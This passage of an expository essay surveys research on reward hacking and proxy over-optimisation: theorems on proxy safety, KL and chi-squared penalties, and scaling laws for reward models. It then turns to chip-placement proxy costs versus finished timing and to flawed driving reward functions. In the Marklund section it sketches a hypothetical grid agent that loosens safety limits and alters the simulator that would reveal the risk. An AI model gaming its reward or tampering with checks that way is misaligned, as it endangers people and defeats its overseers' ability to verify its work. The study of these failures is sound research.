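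In the triangle, the threshold is sin 23°, or about 0.39. Along the edge, the proxy rises at only 0.20 of its full rate, so the optimiser stops when it reaches the edge, where the goal is at 0.49. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.17, so the optimiser would continue to the corner and the goal would fall to 0.40.

The rule prevented a fall in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, where they knew the true angle, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against a fall in every goal within the angle, even though most of them would still be rising when it stops. For the goal 0.55a + 0.45b, stopping at the edge of the triangle leaves a value of 0.51 when 0.55 was available. The goal never fell in about four-fifths of the cases, so the rule often gives up reward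 unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also needs an optimiser that moves gradually, because a planner that jumps straight to the best of 50,000 stored paths has no intermediate steps at which to stop.

### Staying near a reference policy

Designers rarely know the angle between their score and their goal, but they often know how the score behaves in familiar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this to define reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than following the reference policy.

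Laidlaw and colleagues' definition avoids two problems. Hardly any useful proxy meets Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of an unhackable proxy. A very loose definition would count any optimisation that lowers the true reward as hacking, even if the reward function being optimised never resembled the goal. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a mediocre result isn't hacking as long as it beats the reference policy. In the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, average speed counts as a proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated when people drive normally.

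If the correlation holds only near the reference policy, an obvious precaution is to penalise the system for moving away from that policy. Developers of language models already do this. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average the results over the actions the new policy takes.

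Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward's tail is heavy. Suppose the reference policy's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion tries. A new policy that earns such a reward 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. If it instead earns a reward above a million once in 100,000 tries, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. If these extreme rewards are errors, almost none of the increase reflects progress toward the true goal.

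Laidlaw and colleagues change the penalty in two ways. They compare how often the policies visit each state and action, instead of comparing only the choices made in each state, because small changes in movement can add up. An arm that steers half a degree further left at every step hardly changes its individual actions but may end up over the laptop. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is

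sum of (new frequency)² / (reference frequency), minus 1

The χ² penalty is severe for actions the reference policy rarely takes. The two policies that the KL penalty failed to prevent have χ² divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

The χ² divergence also supports a guarantee, which a few lines of algebra can reproduce.

1. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is r, the proxy equals r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × E, where E is an error with a variance of 1.
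2. Changing the policy can move the average of E by at most the square root of the χ² divergence.
3. The gain in true reward is therefore at least (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.44, the true reward must rise by at least 0.35. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. A stronger correlation lets the policy move further before that guarantee is lost.

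Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the training of a language model from human feedback. In all four, optimising the proxy without a penalty produced less true reward than the reference policy, although the proxy and true reward were correlated at the start. Penalising changes in visit frequencies prevented this and improved on the reference policy. With the usual penalty on changes in actions, it was hard in some environments to find a strength that stopped the hacking but still allowed improvement. The χ² penalty was less sensitive to its strength than the KL penalty and often achieved more true reward.

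For a designer of a geometric score, the nearest equivalent is the remedy for extremal errors, which is to restrict the search to options similar to those people have judged. This works only as well as the examples, because the search stays close to them.

### Curves for learned reward models

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained reward models to predict which of two texts a larger "gold-standard" model would prefer, then optimised language models against these imitations. The gold-standard score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

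R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it is back to its starting level.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

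The fall in the true score needs an explanation, because light-tailed, independent errors should let it keep rising, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for ordinary chatbot text were roughly bell-shaped, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent, and that whatever raises a reward model's score by mistake also tends to make the text worse. It's also possible, they say, that a better search would find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had them.

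Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the true gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

One theoretical model assumes that responses have independent, bell-curve rewards. Beyond a divergence of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best, so further optimisation can't reliably find better ones. With 300,000 comparisons that are relevant to every prompt, the limit is about 12.6. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the possible gain by only about a quarter. In experiments with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller reward models, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the result limits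 the gain, it explains a plateau more directly than a fall, but it gives developers a reason to base the optimisation budget on how much data they have.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to communicate to make unlimited optimisation safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

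An agent that acts with no knowledge of the world or the goal is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable agent that maximises an unrelated objective may rearrange everything to achieve it, leaving the true reward near zero. A result is catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold set somewhere between the rewards these two agents would get.

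Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward. In bits, it is

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is most often possible. The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to point to a safe outcome. Dividing by a accounts for the designer's ignorance of which outcomes will be possible. If the safe outcome that the proxy ranks first is impossible, the proxy must also rank another safe outcome above all the dangerous ones, and so on down the ranking.

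If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the brackets come to about 4 bits. If each outcome is possible in one situation in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is feasible, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how extreme the actual values are. Marklund and colleagues think they are very extreme. For an agent that writes software, an outcome is a whole history of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of these histories. They describe an agent that manages the code of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have exposed the risk.

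The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the agent finds the best policy for it. It also assumes that the reward of one outcome can't be used to predict the reward of any other. This last assumption is the least realistic, because preferences generalise. Someone who doesn't want coffee on one laptop doesn't want it on the next one either, and this kind of generalisation is why a weighted sum with three weights can rank billions of paths.

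Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. They argue that the groups hardly help, assuming that all outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same situations. That assumption seems wrong for a broad group. "The cup arrives and everything stays dry" covers countless outcomes, and at least one is nearly always possible, so the factor 1/a would be close to 1. The argument is stronger for goals that nobody can divide into a few broad groups.

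Marklund and colleagues' other main result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. However few bits the designer can communicate, optimising some proxy with some level of pressure does better than an uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. This agrees with the gains Laidlaw and colleagues found near a reference policy. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and level exist, but doesn't show how to find either or how large the gain will be. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting an agent limits its usefulness, and suggest updating the objective as the agent works.

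### Catastrophic proxies that pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a proxy can pass a strict test and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Its simplest model has a finite list of outcomes, and the test limits the share that the proxy may misjudge. If people consider no outcome perfect, the proxy can lead to the worst one by misjudging a single outcome. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two trains and four settings. The proxy gives three settings the same values that people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, where the trains collide. Similarly, a score could be right about 99.998% of 50,000 paths and still send the arm along the worst one.

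Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, no limit on a proxy's share of errors is strict enough. For any such limit, a proxy can follow the goal almost everywhere and still have a spike at the worst point, narrow enough to stay within the limit.

Their third model is closer to a weighted sum with the right features. The proxy includes everything people care about and always prefers more of each feature, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy can lead to a bad outcome only if that outcome is Pareto-efficient and is either possible or a limit of possible outcomes. They describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The efficiency condition also limits how bad the outcome can be. In the triangle, the worst efficient point is worth 0.4, so maximising any score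 that increases with both features yields at least 0.4. Weighted sums are more restricted, because they can't select efficient options that lie inside the convex hull.

Marklund and colleagues count how much information a proxy needs under assumptions about how goals and outcomes vary. Cross and colleagues make no such assumptions and prove only that bad proxies exist. They acknowledge that the spiked proxy isn't natural and that they can't estimate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic one. A weighted sum of lengths and angles is unlikely to have a lone spike at the worst path unless there is a measurement error, such as a sensor returning an absurd distance.

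Both results concern an agent that optimises without limit, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation. One is the *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which chooses at random from a top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one path out of 50,000 has a wildly inflated score, a planner that maximises the score will always choose it. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% will choose it on average once in 500 tries, though it will choose the best path just as rarely.

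## Chip placement: a weighted sum tested against finished designs

Much of the evidence on strong optimisation comes from simulated goals or from theorems about what can happen. Chip designers can test a score more directly by taking a layout that scores well, completing the remaining design steps and measuring the finished design.

### The task and its timing measures

A processor combines large blocks called *macros*, mostly memories, with a far greater number of tiny logic gates called *standard cells*. In macro placement, a person or a program decides where on the chip each macro goes. The goal is a finished design that is fast and small and uses little power. But nobody knows how well a placement meets that goal until software has placed the standard cells, built the network that distributes the clock signal and routed every wire, which can take hours.

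For a chip to work at its intended speed, each signal has to reach its destination by a deadline set by the clock. A signal's *slack* is the time by which it beats the deadline, so a late signal has negative slack. Designers use two summary measures:

- *Worst negative slack* is the slack of the latest signal.
- *Total negative slack* is the sum of all the negative slacks.

Suppose the deadline is 1,000 picoseconds and three signals arrive after 950, 1,020 and 1,050. Their slacks are 50, −20 and −50, so the worst negative slack is −50. The total negative slack is −70, because it excludes the early signal's positive slack.

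### Google's proxy cost

In 2021, researchers at Google described a reinforcement learning system for macro placement in the journal *Nature*. Google later released code for it under the name Circuit Training, and the method is now known as AlphaChip. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and its reward is the negative of a *proxy cost*:

proxy cost = w₁ × wirelength + w₂ × density + w₃ × congestion

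Google released the part of the program that calculates these three costs only in compiled form, which people can't easily read. *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, from the American research institute TILOS, gives formulas that researchers reconstructed with help from Google's engineers. In two test cases, the formulas' results matched Google's to within a ten-millionth.

- *Wirelength*: a *net* is a set of points that the chip's wiring has to connect. The program draws the smallest upright rectangle around the points and adds its width and height. It averages this over all nets, counting those with more connections more heavily, and divides by the width plus the height of the chip.
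- *Density*: the program divides the chip into grid cells and calculates how full each one is. The cost is half the average for the fullest 10% of cells.
- *Congestion*: the program estimates how much of each cell's wiring capacity the nets and macros will use up, horizontally and vertically. The cost is the average of the highest 5% of these values.

On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, density therefore depends only on the fullest 40 cells, and congestion on the highest 40 of 800 values. The wirelength formula is also a simplification. Joining the four corners of a square with 1-millimetre sides takes at least 3 millimetres of horizontal and vertical wire, but the formula gives only 2. For congestion, the program assumes that a wire between two cells makes one horizontal run and one vertical run, but the real wire may have to detour.

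None of the three costs includes a signal's deadline. If two nets count equally, a program can lower the wirelength cost by shortening one by 3 millimetres and lengthening the other by 1. This change slows the chip if the lengthened net carries the signal that arrives last and the shortened net's signal already arrived before its deadline.

The weights also differ between versions. In the public code, wirelength and density have a weight of 1 and congestion has 0.5. Engineers at Google told the researchers that Google's internal version uses 1 for wirelength and 0.5 each for density and congestion.

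### The best score and the worst timing

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, compared this proxy with measurements of finished designs. They later expanded their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used a commercial design tool to complete each layout, including the routing, and then measured its wirelength, power and timing.

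One of their test designs is BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros and at least 686,000 standard cells. The researchers compared six placements of it in an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing technology, using Google's internal weights. AlphaChip produced two, one after training from scratch and one from a pre-trained version that Google had released. Another came from simulated annealing, a search by small random changes like the one that produced the dinosaur-shaped graph drawings. The annealing program made about 40 million moves in each of 80 parallel searches, so it needed a score it could calculate in about a thousandth of a second.

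| Placement | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.878 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | 0.970 | −1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.096 | 0.790 | 1.132 | 1.057 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce (academic program) | 0.050 | 1.049 | 1.153 | 1.151 | −868 |
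| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | −322 |

Of the six placements, the annealed one had the best proxy cost and the human one the worst, but their positions were reversed on total slack. The proxy put only two of the 15 possible pairs in the same order as total slack did. The latest signal was 230 picoseconds late in the annealed design and 97 picoseconds late in the human one. With a clock period of 1,300 picoseconds, the human design could therefore run about 10% faster.

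Different weights could not have corrected the proxy's ranking of these two placements. Their wirelength costs are equal to three decimal places, and the annealed placement is better on both density and congestion. The human placement is therefore not Pareto-efficient on the proxy's three features, just as the best path for the coffee cup was not.

Wirelength has twice the weight of the other two features but the least influence. Across the six placements, the wirelength term varies by 0.05, compared with 0.22 for density and 0.16 for congestion. The annealed and human placements had equal wirelength costs, but after routing, the human design had about 10% less wire.

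The BlackParrot result in 45 nanometres is the most extreme example, and the pattern was weaker in other cases. For BlackParrot in a 12-nanometre technology, the proxy agreed with total slack on eight of the ten pairs of software-generated placements, although the human placement again had the worst proxy cost and the best slack. For MemPool Group, a larger design in the same technology, the annealed placement had the second-best proxy cost and the best total slack.

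### Correlations among low-cost placements

A human expert's placement may differ from a program's in many ways besides its score, which also weakens comparisons between methods. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested the proxy on placements from Circuit Training alone as well. The first study used 15 placements of Ariane, a smaller open-source processor with 133 macros, in the 45-nanometre technology, all with proxy costs below 0.9. The updated study used 30 placements of Ariane in a 7-nanometre technology, with proxy costs below 1.0.

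They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Result in the finished design | 45 nm, 15 placements | 7 nm, 30 placements |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |
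| Area of standard cells | −0.010 | 0.058 |

Fifteen placements form 105 pairs. A correlation of 0.048 means that the proxy and total slack ranked 55 of those pairs in the same order and 50 in opposite orders, hardly better than chance.

Both samples are small. Even if the proxy and slack were unrelated, about a third of samples of 15 would give a correlation further from zero than 0.19. The narrow range of scores also tends to lower the correlations.

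Other results in the updated study are more favourable to the proxy. Cheng and colleagues trained Circuit Training from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane to see how much its results varied. Proxy costs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. The run with the lowest proxy cost had the best slack. Kendall's correlation is 0.72 for these nine runs and 0.29 for ten runs of simulated annealing on the same design. These samples are even smaller, but they make it hard to argue that the proxy contains no information about timing.

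Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on the proxy as an optimisation target is "not a sound physical design strategy". Their evidence supports this better for timing than for wirelength and power, which correlated moderately with the proxy in the 7-nanometre test.

### Objections to the correlation test

Three of AlphaChip's developers, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, responded to the first study in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They object that the study gave no reason for its cut-off at 0.9, which excluded most of its own results, and that it tested a single design in an old technology without adjusting the weights. In newer technologies, wiring becomes congested at lower densities, so the weights on density and congestion probably need to change. They add that similar costs did correlate with final results for AutoDMP, a separate program.

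The updated study used a 7-nanometre design with the weights from Google's internal version, which answers the objection about old technology. It also doubled the number of placements. But the test still covered only one design and had a cut-off, now at 1.0.

A wider range might not have improved the result. The seven methods that Cheng and colleagues tried on the 7-nanometre Ariane produced proxy costs from 0.928 to 1.461. Across these placements, Kendall's correlation between the proxy and total slack is about −0.24, and the human placement again had the worst proxy cost and the best slack. This is weak evidence because it compares different methods, but it doesn't suggest that the correlation would have been strong without the cut-off.

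Adjusting the weights might help more, because a program with different weights would find different placements, some of which might be faster. In the 45-nanometre test of Ariane, the wirelength cost alone had a correlation of 0.317 with total slack, compared with 0.048 for the whole proxy. But the test included only 15 placements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Goldie and colleagues also argue that weak correlations are common in machine learning. They give the example of language models, which learn by guessing the next word, a noisy signal of what their developers want. A weak positive correlation can be useful, but a designer who has to find a fast chip would probably want a better guide. If the scores and slacks followed a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.09 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14. The placement with the best proxy cost out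 of 1,000 would then have a total slack about 0.5 standard deviations better than average, while the best available would be about 3.2 better.

### The separate dispute about reinforcement learning

The two groups mainly disagree about whether reinforcement learning places macros better than older methods. Goldie and colleagues say the first study didn't run their method properly because it omitted pre-training, stopped training too early and collected experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512.

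In the updated study, Cheng and colleagues used Google's pre-trained AlphaChip, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and ran 256 parallel processes. Simulated annealing still reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of nine cases, with far less computing power. On BlackParrot in 45 nanometres, annealing took 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while AlphaChip took 64 hours on eight graphics processors and hundreds of threads.

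As evidence, Goldie and colleagues report that engineers used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of Google's AI processors. In an internal study from 2020, engineers ranked placements of 20 circuit blocks by final quality without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. If those results are representative, the method can produce good finished designs in the setting it was built for. But the study compared whole methods, so it doesn't show how much of that success came from the proxy.

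A better optimiser is useful only if lower proxy costs lead to better chips. Annealing reached the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases but had the better total slack in only four. (The paper's text implies three, but its table shows four.) The same placement had both the lower proxy cost and the better total slack in only three cases. Resolving the dispute over reinforcement learning therefore wouldn't establish whether the proxy cost is a good measure of chip quality.

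### Shorter wires and later signals

Other research groups have found similar problems with wirelength, the feature that most placement programs try to minimise. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced ChiPBench, a set of 20 circuits. They ran six placement programs, completed the designs with the free software OpenROAD, and compared the results with OpenROAD's default placer. The table gives average results for three of the six, with the default placer's results set to 1. Lower is better in every column, and the first column covers only the wires between macros.

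| Program | Estimated macro wirelength | Final wirelength | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

WireMask-EA reduced the estimated wirelength between macros by 35%, but its finished designs had 10% more wire. AutoDMP reduced the final wirelength by 5%, but its total slack was 54% worse. MaskPlace had slightly better total slack than the default placer, although its estimated macro wirelength was by far the longest. The average worst negative slack was worse for all six programs than for the default placer.

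These results show two separate errors. The first is in the measure, because an estimate that ignores the standard cells predicts total wirelength poorly. Wang and colleagues found that a version that includes every net correlates very strongly with final wirelength. The second error is in the choice of features, because even the exact final wirelength correlated only weakly with timing, so a perfect estimate of it would not have solved the problem.

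A version of the Ariane circuit is a particularly clear example. AutoDMP produced the shortest wires of the seven placers, and its latest signal was 0.98 nanoseconds late. MaskPlace produced the longest wires, 38% longer than AutoDMP's, but its latest signal was only 0.35 nanoseconds late. Wang and colleagues explain that the design software added fewer buffers, small circuits that strengthen a signal, to AutoDMP's layout when repairing late signals. This saved area and power but left the timing worse.

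The results vary a good deal around the averages, and only 8 of the 20 circuits contain any macros. The study also compared different programs, so the layouts differed in more than wirelength.

### Finding an earlier test that predicts timing

A designer might look for a measurement that is a better guide than wirelength but faster than a complete test, which takes hours. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) examines how early in the design process a test can predict the final timing.

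They used ten circuits with between 10 and 132 macros. OpenROAD's newer default placer has its own weighted score, and they varied six of its settings, including the weights on area, wirelength and distance from the chip's boundary. For each circuit they tried 20 combinations:

- the default settings
- 12 in which one setting was very high or very low
- 7 that changed several settings together

This produced 200 placements. Chen and Han completed all of them and recorded the timing at each stage. For each circuit, they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the final worst negative slack.

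| Measurement | Average correlation | Range across circuits | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 hours |
| Timing before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 hours |
| Final timing, after detailed routing | 1 | 1 | 3.7 hours |

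*Global routing* assigns each wire a rough path across the chip. *Detailed routing* then fixes the exact position of every wire and takes most of the time. The rough paths are evidently enough to show which signals will be late. A test that stops after global routing takes 12 minutes instead of 3.7 hours, so a designer can run about 18 of them in the time one complete test takes.

The second row shows the risk of choosing a feature by its name. Timing estimated before the clock network exists was almost as uninformative as wirelength, although it sounds much closer to the goal because it estimates the same quantity. Timing estimated after the clock network exists was a good guide for some circuits but misleading for others, much as the Polsby-Popper score was for Indiana's districts in different years.

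With 20 placements per circuit, the individual correlations for wirelength could all be chance variation around zero. The average over ten circuits is more reliable, and the result for global routing is too strong and consistent to be chance. But all 200 placements used one placer and one manufacturing technology, and the study tested wirelength alone, not Google's combination of wirelength, density and congestion. A layout with extremely long wires would surely be slow, so the near-zero correlation applies only to reasonable layouts like these.

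### Optimising the better signal

Twelve minutes is still too long for a program that makes millions of changes. An earlier system, *LaMPlace* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this delay by predicting the results of later stages. Its model, trained on completed examples, predicts wirelength, congestion and both timing measures from the distances between macros. For each pair of macros, the model raises the distance to several powers, multiplies each result by a learned coefficient and adds everything up. The program then places macros one at a time wherever a weighted sum of the predictions is best. Because the formula is simple, the program can quickly calculate the effect of every possible position.

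Geng and colleagues reported average improvements of 43.0% in worst negative slack and 30.4% in total negative slack. According to Chen and Han, however, the model's timing data came mainly from estimates made before the clock network was built, the stage that had a correlation of only 0.05 in their own study. On five ChiPBench circuits, LaMPlace's worst negative slack was on average 32% worse, and its total negative slack 36% worse, than with OpenROAD's newer default placer.

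Chen and Han trained their own predictor, PPAPlace, on timing after global routing. They generated 500 placements for each of ten circuits, which took about 63 hours with 16 tests running at once. The predictor is a neural network that receives a list of the macros with their connections and a map of how densely cells and wires fill each area of the chip.

The same network predicted the actual ranking better when trained on timing from later stages. Kendall's correlation was 0.13 with timing from before routing, 0.31 with timing from after global routing, and 0.34 with final timing. The small gain from final timing would hardly justify tests that take 18 times as long.

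Chen and Han used the predictor in two ways. First, they added it to the objective of an existing program called DREAMPlace:

wirelength + w₁ × density + w₂ × (predicted worst slack + predicted total slack)

Here a larger predicted slack means a later signal, so the program minimises the whole sum. DREAMPlace runs for 200 steps on wirelength and density alone, and then w₂ gradually rises from 0. Afterwards, a second program moves the macros in small steps in whichever direction most improves the predicted timing. The improved objective is still a weighted sum, and it differs mainly in that one of its features predicts the quantity the designer cares about.

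The test used five circuits that were not in the predictor's training data and measured timing after detailed routing. The system improved worst negative slack by an average of 22% and total negative slack by 51% over OpenROAD's newer default placer, while power stayed within 2%. DREAMPlace without the predictor achieved the lowest estimated wirelength of the methods compared, but its worst negative slack was 61% worse than the default placer's and its total negative slack was 92% worse.

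Three of the five test circuits were close relatives of circuits in the training data. The other two, both versions of Ariane, showed smaller gains of 15% and 38%. Chen and Han also chose the weight w₂ by trying four values on one of the test circuits, so the results for that circuit may be slightly inflated.

That trial also showed that putting too much weight on a better feature, in this case the prediction, can make the actual timing worse. Relative to the default placer, the circuit's worst slack was 0.92 with a weight of 0.001, 0.82 with 0.01 and 0.90 with 0.05, where lower is better.

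The same thing happened when the second program adjusted the macros. On that circuit, the relative worst slack fell from 0.82 to 0.76 over the first 20 steps, and the prediction followed it closely. After step 22 the actual slack began to get worse, a mild extremal failure that occurred because the layout no longer resembled those in the training data. The program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing, which Chen and Han say limits moderate overshoot. They also suggest stopping the search when a layout becomes too different from the training data.

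## Testing the objective before optimising it

A full test of a chip layout takes hours and can start only after an optimiser has produced the layout. A designer can find many errors in a score much earlier, using only the formula and a few examples of good and bad outcomes. The designer calculates each example's score and compares it with what people think of that example.

### Eight checks for a reward function

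Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the original researchers.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results |
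| Preference order | Two outcomes that the score ranks differently from nearly everyone |
| Risk | A higher chance of disaster than people would accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour by a trained system that earns it extra reward |
| Missing features | Results that matter but don't affect the score |
| Redundant features | One result that counts twice |
| Trial and error | Weights that someone adjusted until one particular system behaved well |
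| Incomplete description | Details of the task, such as a time limit, that nobody wrote down |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure in the top half of the table as a flaw and one in the bottom half as a warning. Only the search for loopholes needs a trained system.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the objective rewarded a particular way of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Another rewarded a racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept the car from taking the best line. These designers treated a means as an end, a mistake that is easy to miss because such rewards often make a system learn faster. The designer sees an improvement and may not realise that the best achievable result has got worse.

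Warning signs were also common. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error, and only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully described its task.

### A crash or a parked car

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues chose two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, the car never leaves its parking space.

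They applied this test to a reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It is a weighted sum of five features:

- 1 point for each metre of progress towards the destination
- 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of added speed
- −0.00002 points times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1
- −2 points times the share of the car that moves onto the pavement
- −2 points times the share of the car that moves into the other lane

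Suppose the trip is one kilometre long and the car reaches 60 kilometres per hour. The crash destroys the car and leaves it entirely in the other lane.

| Outcome | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car that crashes scores 501 points more than the parked car. The penalty for destroying the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Discounting later rewards, as most of these projects did in training, wouldn't correct this ranking, because the car earns its points for progress before it crashes.

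Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of them scored the crash above the parked car. Such a reversal makes a proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but a trained car won't necessarily crash on purpose, because arriving safely still scores highest. The error matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in thick fog, because setting out then scores higher than staying parked.

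The same method can test a single feature. Many designers measure progress by the share of the route the car completes. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway is as good as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second service for their own commutes.

### How much risk a score allows

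A reward function can rank a safe arrival, a parked car and a crash in the right order and still allow far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score.

One reward function for crossing a junction gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A successful crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash scores −10.1. Compared with waiting, a success gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1, so about five successes make up for one crash. A car that crashes at every seventh junction therefore scores higher than one that never moves.

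The most cautious of the nine reward functions broke even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The comparison is rough, since it relies on assumed trip lengths and police-reported crashes, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the estimate is off by a considerable amount.

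Correcting the ranking of outcomes takes a much smaller penalty than correcting the acceptable crash risk. In the CARLA example, any crash penalty above 501 points ranks the parked car above the crash. To require 1,000 safe one-kilometre trips for every crash, the penalty would have to be about a million points.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low, since a car that loses a million points in every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves. They also suggest measuring every feature in money, so that the designer can base the weights on outside sources. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death was worth $11.60.

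### From objectives to measurable terms

These checks find faults in an existing score. Shi and Knox propose a way to build one with fewer faults, in three stages.

The designer begins by listing everything the task should achieve and asking why each item matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks both matter because they save time, so "minimise time" replaces them as a *fundamental objective*. Driving safely and smoothly becomes "minimise collisions" and "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then chooses at least one measurable outcome for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

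In the second stage, the designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and rates each outcome by, for example, the effort of measuring it. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An efficient algorithm finds the set of measurements with the lowest total rating that covers everything the designer cares about.

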